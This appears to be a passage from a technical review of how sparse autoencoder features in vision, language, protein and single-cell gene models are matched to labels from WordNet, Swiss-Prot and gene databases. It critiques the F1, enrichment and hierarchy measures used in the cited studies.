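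The feature's errors all concern dogs, so a researcher who used it to find animals would miss every dog. The F1 of 0.82 doesn't show this, because the score would be the same if the feature missed 120 classes scattered across the animal kingdom.

Searching for a better formula makes the problem worse. "Animal AND NOT dog" has an IoU of 1, so it describes exactly when the feature is active. But it suggests that the network has a concept of animals that excludes dogs, when the network may well represent dogs as animals and the exception exists only in the SAE. A decision tree trained on the 20 highest and 20 lowest activations might miss the exception, because if the low group contains no dogs, the test "is it an animal?" classifies all 40 inputs correctly.

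Klotz and colleagues' method of combining features with OR helps if a single dog feature has absorbed the concept, because "animal feature OR dog feature" covers all 400 classes. If each breed has its own feature, the combination needs 121 features, far more than their limit of three. A linear probe is a better check, because if it recognises dogs as animals from the network's activations, the network has the information and the gap comes from the dictionary.

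Matryoshka SAEs are one proposed remedy. Their smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the input on its own, so a specific feature outside it can't represent part of the input in place of a general feature inside it. In a simulation in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the general features stayed active regardless of which specific feature was active.

### Requirements for a hierarchy of features

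Scoring features one at a time doesn't show whether a dictionary as a whole forms a hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out seven requirements for such a hierarchy, with a measure for each. In their running example, "tennis" is the general feature, or parent, and "tennis racket" is one of its more specific children.

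| Requirement | In the example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | each feature stands for something recognisable | average similarity of the images that activate the feature |
| Hierarchical abstractness | "tennis" is more general than "tennis racket" | share of links where the parent's images are less alike than the child's |
| Sibling similarity | "tennis racket" and "tennis serve" are related | similarity between the children's strongest images |
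| Activation implication | if "tennis racket" is active, so is "tennis" | share of the child's active images on which the parent is active |
| Activation dominance | "tennis" is usually at least as active as "tennis racket" | share of images activating both where the parent is at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | "tennis" usually occurs with one of its children | share of the parent's active images on which some child is active |
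| Conditional correlation | "tennis" gets stronger as its children do | rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

None of these measures needs a knowledge base. The interpretability measure comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). When people in that study chose which of two sets of images was more focused, their choice matched the measure in 79 percent of cases. Grandien and colleagues also use it to measure how specific a feature is. To check this use, they applied the measure to ImageNet's hierarchy, treating each class or group as a perfect feature. The more general concept had the lower score in 94 percent of the hierarchy's links. They use WordNet to test the measure, which can then score features that have no WordNet label.

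Absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense violates activation implication, since the child is active while the parent is silent. Grandien and colleagues call this the hard form and also describe a soft form, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child strengthens. Suppose three photographs activate "tennis racket" at 1, 2 and 3, and "tennis" at 3, 2 and 1. Activation implication holds perfectly, but the correlation between the two features is −1. If a researcher counts only the strongest activations, soft absorption can turn into a gap, because the photographs with the clearest rackets are the first to be excluded from the "tennis" feature.

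The team tested six SAE designs on CLIP, on DINOv2 and on the image-processing part of Google's Gemma-4. Most of these designs don't specify which feature is the parent of which, so the team built the links with a method from *CFM* (2026), a study of concepts in image models. The method links two features if the candidate parent is active on images that account for at least 90 percent of the child's total activation, so images that activate the child more strongly count for more. It then removes small groups and features with too many children.

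On CLIP, about a third of the features of a standard TopK SAE fit into the hierarchy, nearly all of them on two levels. The general and specific features were mostly sensible, but the activation strengths of parents and children were inconsistent, and parents were often active when none of their children were. A Matryoshka design that varies the number of active features did better, with just over half of its features in the hierarchy and about 1,150 of them on the third level or deeper. All designs had many groups in which the parent's activation weakened as its children's strengthened.

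Grandien and colleagues conclude that both forms of absorption damage the hierarchies. Their evidence is more direct for the soft form, because the 90 percent rule excludes any pair with severe hard absorption before the measurement begins. Such pairs appear only as missing links, but a feature may also lack a link because the dictionary contains nothing more general to link it to.

A rule based on joint activation can also link unrelated features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a feature for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". A separate feature for those political words was active only when the time feature was, so the usual test counted politics as a kind of time. Features that are active on a large share of all tokens cause the same problem, because they become parents of almost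 everything. Cao and colleagues add a second condition:

$$S(p, c) = \min\left(d_c^{*} \cdot d_c,\; d_c^{*} \cdot d_p\right)$$

Here *d_c* and *d_p* are the decoder directions of the child and the parent, and *d_c\** is the direction that a linear probe learns for the child's concept. The score is high only if both features point towards that concept. The score was low for the political feature because the time feature contributed little to rebuilding it.

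Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to each general feature and runs it only when that feature is active, so an active child always implies an active parent. On Gemma-2-2B, this produced a "marriage" feature with children for divorce and engagement, and it improved reconstruction. But when Grandien and colleagues trained the same architecture on image models, the children had no clear meaning and were usually less specific than their parents. A dictionary can therefore score well on joint activation without containing a hierarchy of concepts.

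A hierarchy of features can also make sense to people but differ from WordNet's. In CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" feature with child features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and the word "pool" links all three. WordNet has separate synsets for the different meanings of "pool", so the feature's lowest common concept would be very general and its coverage close to 0. Grandien and colleagues also found angels among the birds, probably because of the wings.

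### WordNet families in language models

Diera and Scherp also used WordNet to test language models. They took 1,000 word pairs for each of several relations and trained a probe to recognise the relation from a model's activations. They then added or removed the SAE features that mattered most to the probe. In Meta's Llama 3.1, adding features readily made the probe report a hypernym, but removing them did little to stop it. For hyponyms, both adding and removing features readily changed the probe's answer. The step from "dog" to "animal" therefore seems to depend on many overlapping features, so matching it to a single feature would miss most of it. Diera and Scherp measured these effects on the probe and don't claim that the model's own output would change in the same way.

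*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses WordNet to test a theory of absorption. The paper applies the term to a different failure, in which the members of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared "fruit" direction. The general concept may then match well while "apple" has no feature of its own. This is almost the reverse of the animal example, where the general feature has gaps and the specific ones work.

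The theory compares the costs of two ways to represent a family. Each member's direction is the family's shared direction plus a part of its own, with length α. If *k* members are present at once and each active feature costs a fixed amount λ, separate features rebuild the input exactly at a cost of λ*k*. A single shared feature costs only λ but loses the individual parts, which adds an error of α²*k*. The shared feature is at least as cheap when

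$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 for a family of two and 0.31 for a family of five. Families whose members differ little (small α) should therefore collapse first. In simulated data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15 percent in all 30 settings.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a real model, Pythia-160m, a small language model with public SAEs. They took families of nouns from WordNet and estimated each family's threshold, using family size in place of *k*. They then measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the family's shared direction than its members' individual directions. The theory predicts a negative correlation between the threshold and this gap.

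They chose the exact measure on 50 families and fixed it before testing it on new ones. The correlations below control for family size.

| Layer | First set of families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.68 (50 families) | −0.61 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.93 (50 families) | −0.91 (41 families) |

The result on new families is much stronger evidence than the result on the first set, where the team could pick whichever measure worked best and picked different ones for the two layers. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the members of each family with words from other families. None of the 500 replacements gave a correlation as strong, so the effect doesn't come merely from the way the two quantities are computed. However, the replacement words didn't match the originals in frequency or WordNet depth, and either mismatch could contribute to the difference.

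The team had originally planned a different test. Before collecting data, they committed to measuring the share of a family's words that have the same strongest feature, and to counting a correlation of −0.6 or lower as success. The correlation was +0.41, which they attribute mainly to family size. If every word has a different strongest feature, the share is a quarter in a family of four words but only a tenth in a family of ten. Small families also have higher estimated thresholds, so the share and the threshold rise together. This convincingly explains the positive sign, but when the team corrected for family size, the correlation fell to around zero instead of turning negative. The planned test also failed on a larger model.

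In a final experiment, Zhang and colleagues added directions to Pythia's activations at layer 6 and measured how strongly the model then favoured the family's name. Adding the shared direction raised this preference slightly, subtracting it lowered it, and random directions had almost no effect. But adding a member's direction raised the preference by exactly as much as adding the shared one. The experiment therefore shows that this region of the activations is related to fruit, but not that the model or the dictionary separates "fruit" from "apple".

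## Protein databases as a source of labels

Bau and colleagues used labelled pixels to check where in a picture a feature was active. A similar check is possible for proteins because biologists have recorded what many individual parts of proteins do. Linking inputs to records is also easier than it was for the painters, since the network's input is the same sequence that the database describes.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds and are called residues once they are in the chain. Swiss-Prot, the manually curated section of the protein database UniProt, often describes specific residues in a protein. A record might state that residues 60 to 240 form a domain (a part with its own structure or function), that three of these residues bind a zinc ion, and that another takes part in the reaction the protein catalyzes.

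A protein language model learns to fill in hidden amino acids, much as a text model learns to fill in missing words. It trains on sequences without annotations and produces a list of activations for every residue.

### Matching features to Swiss-Prot

In *InterPLM* (2024, later published in Nature Methods), Simon and Zou compared the features of a protein language model with Swiss-Prot annotations. They used ESM-2-8M, the smallest model in the ESM-2 family, which has six layers of 320 neurons each. For each layer, they trained SAEs with 10,240 features and rescaled every feature so that its highest activation on a sample of 50,000 proteins was 1. They turned the annotations into 433 concepts, such as "zinc finger" and "signal peptide", each of which is either present or absent at a given residue.

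For every pair of feature and concept, a program computes F1 at five activation thresholds between 0 and 0.8 and keeps the best value. This produces about 22 million scores per layer, so some will be high by chance. Simon and Zou therefore split the proteins in half, searched for matches in one half, the validation set, and counted only those with an F1 above 0.5 in both halves.

| | Units per layer | Matching units, best layer | Concepts matched, at most |
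|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, model with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

The SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons, so the raw counts exaggerate its advantage. The share of units that match a concept is 25 percent for features and 14 percent for neurons. The number of concepts is better evidence, because 320 neurons could have covered 143 concepts but covered only 15. The test may still slightly understate how well neurons match concepts, because neurons can take negative values and the test counts a neuron as active only when its value is high. It would miss a neuron whose value is low when a concept is present.

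The figure of 2,548 is uncertain. Simon and Zou also state that Swiss-Prot labels less than 20 percent of features across layers, and their methods section describes counting pairs of features and concepts, which would count some features more than once. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 features instead, with the same numbers for neurons and concepts. The difference between the two feature counts is too small to affect the comparison.

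For the control in the last row, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each weight matrix of ESM-2 and trained new SAEs on the resulting activations. No feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each matched a single kind of amino acid. This makes sense because even a shuffled network turns each kind of amino acid into a different pattern of activations. Features for a single amino acid rarely match biological concepts. A feature for cysteine, for example, would be active at every disulfide bond, a link between two cysteines. But if only a quarter of cysteines had that annotation, the feature's F1 for "disulfide bond" would be at most 0.40.

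For each layer, Simon and Zou chose the SAE that best matched Swiss-Prot, from 20 candidates for the real model but only six for the shuffled one. This put the control at a disadvantage, but it can hardly explain a difference between zero and thousands. A more serious limitation is that they split the proteins at random. Close relatives can end up in both halves, so the held-out test doesn't show whether a feature would detect the same concept in an unfamiliar protein family.

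In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) repeated the test on a much larger model, ESM2-3B. SAEs for this model matched 233 of 476 concepts, compared with 72 to 95 for ESM-2-8M SAEs with the same number of features (20,480). The extra matches therefore probably come from what the larger model has learned. Most of the gain was in domains, where coverage rose to 76 percent, from 20 to 28 percent for the smaller model. The large model's SAEs still matched only five or six of 37 short motifs.

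### Counting recall by domain

The F1 in these studies is not the usual one. Simon and Zou noticed that features were often active on just a few residues of a long domain, which gives them very low recall. They therefore computed precision over residues but recall over domains:

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{\text{active residues with the annotation}}{\text{active residues}}$$

$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all domains with the annotation}}$$

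Here the feature is a detector of the concept, the reverse of the convention used for the "pets neuron".

Feature 7653 shows how much this changes the result. It has perfect precision and is active on two residues in each of the test set's 45 domains from tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its recall per residue is 0.011, which implies that the domains have about 180 residues each.

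| Recall counted by | Found | Total | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| residue | 90 | about 8,200 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| domain | 45 | 45 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The adjustment is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the feature recognises tyrosine recombinases, since an F1 of 0.02 would wrongly suggest that it has nothing to do with them. But an F1 of 1.0 suggests that "tyrosine recombinase domain" fully describes the feature, although it activates on only about 1 percent of the domain. Any other feature that activated on a single residue in each domain would get the same score and label, because the adjusted score doesn't penalise a feature for being narrower than its label.

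It also makes high recall easy to achieve by chance. A feature active on a random 1 percent of residues would have a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent, chance of being active at least once in a 200-residue domain. Such a feature would still fail on precision, because its active residues would rarely have the annotation, unless the concept covered about a third of all residues.

When recall is 1, a precision of just over one third is enough for an F1 above 0.5, so features that are broader than their label can pass this threshold. Simon and Zou describe three features labelled as the "beta barrel" of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped part of certain bacterial membrane proteins. One is specific to these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two are also active on beta barrels in other proteins and have F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611. If their recall is 1, their precision is about 0.66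 and 0.44, and more than half of the residues where the last feature is active are outside the labelled structure.

Reporting recall both ways would show which features are narrow. One could also look for a more specific annotation inside the domain. For tyrosine recombinases, Swiss-Prot marks the tyrosine that bonds with the DNA during the reaction, and feature 7653 might be active there.

### Finer labels from the shape of the protein

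Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, used proteins' three-dimensional shape to look for finer descriptions of features. They described the surroundings of each residue with 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and how many other residues are close by, along with rough information about the amino acids. For each feature of an SAE on ESM-2-8M, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers which residues activate the feature.

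Four of the features have the same label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", in InterPro, a database that combines several collections of protein families and domains. They are active on different parts of that domain, and on the proteins they share, their active residues usually don't overlap at all. The classifier predicted each feature well. Someone who looked only at the label would have thought the four features were duplicates.

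Across the whole dictionary, geometry is much less informative than the headline figure suggests. In layer 4, 93.5 percent of features passed a significance test for at least one kind of annotation, and 92.8 percent passed it for geometry. Setlur and colleagues measured the strength of the predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.01 because features are active on roughly 1 percent of residues. Among the features that passed for geometry, the scores were:

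| Area under the precision–recall curve | Share of features in layer 4 |
|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 82% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 12% |
| above 0.6 | 6% |

A feature can easily beat chance on this test. A feature for the amino acid proline would probably pass, because proline puts a kink in the chain. The test compares each score with scores for randomly shuffled residues, but shuffling breaks up runs of neighbouring active residues. The shuffled scores therefore vary less than the scores of a feature that is active on random stretches of the chain, which makes the test easier to pass. The 6 percent is a better estimate of how many features can be described by geometry.

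The shapes mostly come from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structure, rather than from experiments. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that using one model's predictions to interpret another may be circular, and they checked a small sample against measured structures. They also tested whether ESM-2 uses the features. When they gradually switched off a feature associated with contacts between distant parts of the chain, the contacts that the model predicted changed steadily.

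### Missing annotations

As with the materials graph, a feature without a match may be meaningless, or the database may be incomplete. Swiss-Prot sometimes has no term for what a feature detects, such as the hexapeptide beta helix, a coiled structure for which Simon and Zou found a feature. The vocabulary for short motifs is especially limited. ELM, a specialised database of these motifs, had only about 350 curated entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*.

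Simon and Zou used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe features that Swiss-Prot doesn't cover. Claude described each feature from the database records of some proteins, then predicted the feature's highest activation on others. The median auto-interpretability score, based on these predictions, was 0.72 for 1,200 features. The accuracy of a feature's description had almost no correlation with how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot (0.11), so many features without a match probably have a describable meaning. However, the records also included each protein's name and family. Because Claude predicted one value per protein, it could score well by recognising the right family without identifying which residues matter.

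In other cases, Swiss-Prot has the right term but nobody has added it to a particular protein. The score then counts a correct activation as an error. Suppose a feature detects a motif perfectly, but only a share *c* of the proteins with the motif have the annotation. Recall is 1 and precision is *c*, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+c}$$

If curators have annotated 60 percent of the cases, the feature scores 0.75. If they have annotated 20 percent, it scores 0.33 and fails the test, even though it makes no mistakes.

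Simon and Zou used features to find missing annotations in Swiss-Prot. One feature is active on a single residue of the Nudix box, a motif that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot. In the exception, the sequence around the active residue closely resembled the annotated motifs, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif for that protein, so the feature's apparent error was almost certainly an omission in Swiss-Prot. They found a similar omission for the peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also confirms. They used a third feature to suggest binding sites in enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, but these have no outside confirmation.

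It is less clear what the features add to existing tools. Reviewers of the study on the website PREreview ask why the Nudix protein had no annotation. The usual way to fill such a gap is to search for similar sequences with the program BLAST and copy their annotations. The reviewers also ask whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had the label. A feature would be most useful where neither BLAST nor TrEMBL provides a label.

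These examples make every other "false positive" ambiguous. If a feature is active on a protein without the annotation, the annotation may be missing, the feature may respond to something broader than the concept, or the protein may have a sequence that looks like an active site but no longer works as one. A missing annotation makes the score too low, but in the other two cases the label doesn't fully fit the feature. Checking only the mismatches that look like omissions would bias the score upwards. It would be fairer to have an expert judge a random sample of false positives without knowing the feature's activations, and use the result to correct the precision. Simon and Zou don't estimate what share of the false positives are omissions.

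### Labelled features and covered concepts

A more recent comparison shows that the share of features with a label can be a misleading summary. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins (folding) and then to answer questions about their function. For each residue in a protein, the model receives a list of numbers from ESM-C, a protein language model. While folding the protein, the general-purpose model stores more numbers for each residue, which it later uses to answer questions.

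Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on ESM-C's output and on these stored numbers. For the stored numbers, they trained SAEs both before and after training the model on the Gene Ontology, a formal vocabulary for what genes and proteins do. They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot annotations on 100,000 proteins, using 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins.

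| SAE trained on | Features with a label | Domains, repeats and motifs covered (of 179) | Binding sites covered (of 141) | Active sites covered (of 69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-C output | 21.3% | 37 | 17 | 7 |
| RumiFold, before Gene Ontology training | 13.6% | 50 | 32 | 13 |
| RumiFold, after Gene Ontology training | 13.7% | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| nothing (untrained dictionary) | 1.1% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

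ESM-C has the largest share of features with a label but the fewest concepts with a dedicated feature, 61 of 389 compared with 118 for the final RumiFold model. Most of its labelled features detect protein families, and a model can have many such features but none for most active sites. The share of labelled features indicates how much of the dictionary a database can explain, but the number of concepts covered is more useful to a biologist looking for a particular site.

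"Untrained" in the last row means that the dictionary's weights were not trained, so the row shows how many labels arise without training the SAE. Simon and Zou instead trained new SAEs on a protein model with shuffled weights, which shows how many labels arise without what the protein model has learned. The 1.1 percent is low partly by design, because Lu and colleagues label a feature only when it beats an untrained dictionary at recognising the concept in proteins set aside for testing. InterPLM used a different test, an F1 above 0.5, so the 13.7 percent does not show that RumiFold's features are harder to interpret than InterPLM's.

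Only about one labelled feature in a hundred is specific to a kind of residue, such as histidines that bind the molecule ubiquinone (an F1 of 0.96) or cysteines in disulfide bonds (0.75). Lu and colleagues call their scores lower bounds because missing annotations count as negatives. This is right if the gaps are random, but an unusual member of a family may be less likely both to have the annotation and to activate the feature. The feature's failure to activate is then not counted as a miss, so its recall looks better than it is.

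### Descriptions for every feature

Language models can describe every feature in a dictionary, even when a database can label only a small share of them. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used a dictionary that Candido and colleagues released in January 2026. This dictionary comes from the same protein model that supplies RumiFold's input, but from a different layer, and it also has 16,384 features. GPT-5 agents described all of them and sorted them into categories, including 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 binding sites and 1,189 catalytic functions.

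A language model can write something plausible about almost any set of proteins, so a description for every feature does not mean that every feature has a match. Hu and colleagues used the dictionary to sort 4,868 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reactions they catalyse. A simple classifier given only the 64 most active features of each protein was right 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.3 percent for a classifier based on fragments of three amino acids and 80.5 percent for a BLAST search.

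The classifier's accuracy shows that the features contain information about enzymes, but it doesn't test the features' descriptions. The classifier doesn't use the descriptions, so shuffling them wouldn't change its accuracy. The most informative features for each class provide better evidence about the descriptions. For hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds using water, the top feature's description refers to the arrangement of three residues that many hydrolases use for the reaction. The descriptions of the top features for other classes also fit known chemistry. But this checks only a handful of features, selected because they separate the classes well, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

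### Annotations as part of the training

Another response to features without labels is to build the labels into the SAE. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reserve one feature for each concept they want to represent and leave the rest free. Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{annotation}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{axiom}}$$

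The first loss term is the usual reconstruction error. The second penalises wrong predictions of the annotations, and the third penalises violations of rules from the Gene Ontology, such as the rule that one function is a kind of another. A reserved feature takes its direction from the part of the network that predicts its concept. If that part gives the concept a probability above one half, the program also raises the feature's activation to at least the average activation of the free features, because the SAE would otherwise rely mostly on the free ones.

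ProtSAE's reserved features matched Gene Ontology terms better than ordinary SAE features did, partly because its training rewards such matches. When an ordinary SAE has a feature for zinc binding, the match is evidence that the concept is prominent in the protein model's activations. A ProtSAE feature for zinc binding shows only that a program can learn from labels to find the concept in those activations, as a linear probe does.

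A linear probe is therefore the fairer comparison. In predicting protein function, ProtSAE reached a maximum F-measure of 0.579, compared with 0.537 for a probe and 0.444 for the best ordinary SAE. The probe had a larger area under the precision–recall curve (0.522 against 0.487). ProtSAE is about as good as a probe at finding known concepts, and researchers can also use its features to change the protein model's output. But it can't show whether the model would have separated those concepts by itself.

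### Checks that don't depend on the annotations

Changing a feature's activation can show differences that its label doesn't describe. Simon and Zou compared two kinds of features that are active on the amino acid glycine. Some are active on glycine anywhere, with F1 scores of up to 0.995, and others are active on glycines that occur at every third position, as in the protein collagen. Simon and Zou raised the activation of each kind on a single glycine and looked at the model's prediction for a hidden residue three positions later. The features for repeated glycines made glycine more likely there, while the general ones affected only the position where Simon and Zou changed the activation. The label "glycine" would fit the residues of both kinds, but it would not describe how the repeat features affect the prediction. Simon and Zou tried this on only a few short sequences.

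Laboratory measurements provide another check. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* first matches SAE features to residue annotations, such as "ATP binding site", and then compares them with experiments that measure how mutations affect a protein's function. Proteins tended to lose more function when a mutation reduced a matched feature's activation at more positions. The experiments weren't used to choose the features, so this is evidence that the matched features track something relevant to the protein's function. However, a damaging mutation might disturb many features at once, including unlabeled ones. Repeating the analysis with unmatched features would show whether matched features predict damage better.

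## Gene databases, and the gap between annotation and causal knowledge

Swiss-Prot describes individual residues, so Simon and Zou could check a protein feature position by position. Gene databases are less detailed, and mostly list which genes take part in a process, such as DNA replication, without recording what each gene does in a particular cell. Researchers who study models of gene activity therefore test whether a feature's strongest genes belong to the same recorded process more often than expected by chance.

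*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied this test to every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. About half of Geneformer's features matched at least one recorded set of genes, and switching off a sample of them mostly affected the genes in their matching sets. But a comparison with experiments on living cells gave almost no sign that Geneformer had learned which genes control which others.

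### Two models of gene activity

Nearly every cell in the body has the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in each cell. Geneformer and scGPT each learned from about 30 million cells measured this way. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes ranked by their relative activity and learns to fill in genes hidden during training, according to *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. scGPT receives each gene's name and measured activity.

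Each position in the input is a gene, so a feature has one activation for every gene in every cell. Kendiukhov trained a TopK SAE on each layer, which keeps the 32 strongest features at each position. The Geneformer dictionaries have 4,608 features for each of 18 layers and come from K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line common in laboratories. The scGPT dictionaries have 2,048 features for each of 12 layers and come from immune, kidney and lung cells.

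### The enrichment test

For each feature, a program averages the activation on every gene and takes the 20 highest genes. It then compares this list with gene sets from five databases, including the Gene Ontology. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 20 genes drawn at random would overlap with a set at least as much as the feature's genes do. If the background contains *N* genes, *K* of them in the set, and *k* of the feature's 20 genes are in the set, the probability is

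$$p = \sum_{x=k}^{20} \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{N-K}{20-x}}{\binom{N}{20}}$$

If 40 of the 2,000 genes in the background belong to the set "DNA replication", a random list of 20 genes would contain an average of 0.4 genes from that set.

| Of the feature's 20 genes, in the set | p-value | F1 between the 20 genes and the set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.0067 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.00053 | 0.13 |
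| 5 | 0.00003 | 0.17 |

If the program tests 1,000 sets, some will match by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this less strictly than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank *i* a limit of 0.05 × *i*/1,000. It then finds the last p-value within its limit and accepts every set up to that rank. This keeps the expected share of false matches among the accepted sets below 5 percent.

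The smallest p-value has a limit of 0.00005, so five shared genes would be enough even if no other set matched. Four shared genes would fail if no other set matched, but they would pass if ten other sets had smaller p-values, because the limit at rank 11 is 0.00055. This can easily happen because databases contain many overlapping sets, and a feature that matches "DNA replication" will often match "DNA metabolic process" and "cell cycle" too.

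Enrichment is a much weaker requirement than predicting a feature's activations. With five shared genes, 15 of the feature's strongest genes are outside the set and 35 genes in the set are missing from the list. Reaching the F1 of 0.5 that Simon and Zou required would take 15 shared genes. The test also ignores every gene below the top 20, and it can attach many terms to one feature. Annotated Geneformer features average almost eight terms each. A decision tree, by contrast, has to combine its properties into one definition and classify the inputs with it.

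Some labels are hard to take literally. One feature in Geneformer's first layer is labelled "B cell activation", but Kendiukhov trained the dictionary it belongs to only on K562 cells, which are not B cells. The feature's strongest genes include JAK1, which takes part in signalling in many kinds of cell.

The p-value also depends on the background set of genes, which Kendiukhov doesn't state. If the 40 genes for DNA replication are all active in K562 cells, three shared genes give a p-value of 0.0067 against a background of 2,000 active genes and 0.000008 against 20,000 human genes. With the larger background, sets of genes that are active in the sampled cells would look enriched in many features simply because inactive genes can't appear in any feature's list.

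### Annotation rates without a random control

| | Features | With at least one annotation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 82,525 | 43,241 | 52.4% |
| scGPT | 24,527 | 7,595 | 31.0% |

The totals leave out features that were never active in a test sample. Several features can have the same label, so the totals don't equal the number of distinct concepts. In Geneformer, the share of features with an annotation falls from 59 percent in the first layer to 45 percent in the ninth, then rises to 56 percent before ending at 47 percent in the last. Kendiukhov suggests that the middle layers do more abstract computation, which is harder to describe with a single term.

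Random lists of genes are very unlikely to produce these rates. If Kendiukhov corrected the tests for each feature separately and used the right background, a random list would receive a label at most about 5 percent of the time. But a feature's strongest genes can be related for reasons that have nothing to do with training. For example, a Geneformer with random weights would still receive the genes in ranked order. A feature that responded to early positions would pick out genes unusually active in K562 cells, and many of those could belong to "cell cycle" because these cells divide quickly.

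Kendiukhov didn't repeat the test on a network with random weights or with a random dictionary, so we don't know how much of the 52.4 percent comes from what Geneformer learned, how much the SAE added, or whether the dip in the middle layers would also appear in an untrained network. The closest comparison in the study is with singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which activations vary most. Only 189 SAE features point roughly along one of the top 50 such directions in their layer, and 14.3 percent of those have an annotation, compared with 52.5 percent of the rest. But those 189 features also come from an SAE trained on a trained network, so they can't show what would arise without learning.

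*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* includes a more useful baseline, the model's raw activations. In one layer of AIDO.Cell, about 64 percent of SAE features had a significant Gene Ontology annotation, compared with about 34 percent of raw activations. These rates aren't directly comparable with Kendiukhov's, because the models, cells and databases differ. But if a third of ordinary neurons can pass an enrichment test, the 31.0 percent reported for scGPT may be no higher than the rate for its own neurons.

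Features without an annotation are just as hard to interpret. Some may respond to technical differences between measurements. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* found both such differences and biological signals in the features of Geneformer, scGPT and a third model. Kendiukhov found that at least 95 percent of unannotated features in four layers belong to groups of features that are active together and include annotated ones. However, each layer has only 6 to 12 such groups, and they cover nearly all features, so Kendiukhov concedes that almost any feature would end up in one.

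### Ranking genes by their effect on a feature

A gene can be highly active whenever a feature is active without affecting the feature. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, tried to exclude such genes before testing for enrichment. They studied scGPT and scVI, a smaller model with a different design, using one list of activations per cell instead of one per gene.

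For each feature, Claye and colleagues took the ten cells that activated it most and paired each with the three most similar cells in which it was silent. They then replaced the activity of one gene at a time with its value from the silent cell, measured how far the feature's activation fell, and ranked the genes by their average effect. Changing the top-ranked genes reduced the feature's activation more than changing the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups of cells. *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) had earlier introduced a tool that links features to gene sets automatically. Claye and colleagues criticize that approach for relying on such differences in activity.

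Their enrichment test uses the whole gene ranking instead of a fixed list of 20 genes, and checks whether the genes in a set cluster near the top. An immunologist also interpreted 20 features and 20 neurons from each model without knowing which were which. Features were easier to interpret than neurons in both the immunologist's assessment and the enrichment test, a comparison that Kendiukhov's study lacks. Even so, nearly half of the features remained uninterpreted.

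The expert's labels were sometimes more specific than the enriched terms. For one scVI feature, the best enriched term was "positive regulation of immune response", while the expert recognised plasmacytoid dendritic cells, a type of immune cell. The test could not have given that answer, because the part of the Gene Ontology that Claye and colleagues used lists processes, not cell types. It also has no entry for 270 of the 1,200 genes in scGPT's input or for 5,113 of the 8,000 in scVI's. Claye and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which interpretations are biased towards what biologists have already studied.

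Their ranking shows which genes make a feature active in the model, but not what the model then does with the feature or whether those genes affect one another in a cell.

### Matching, use and causal knowledge

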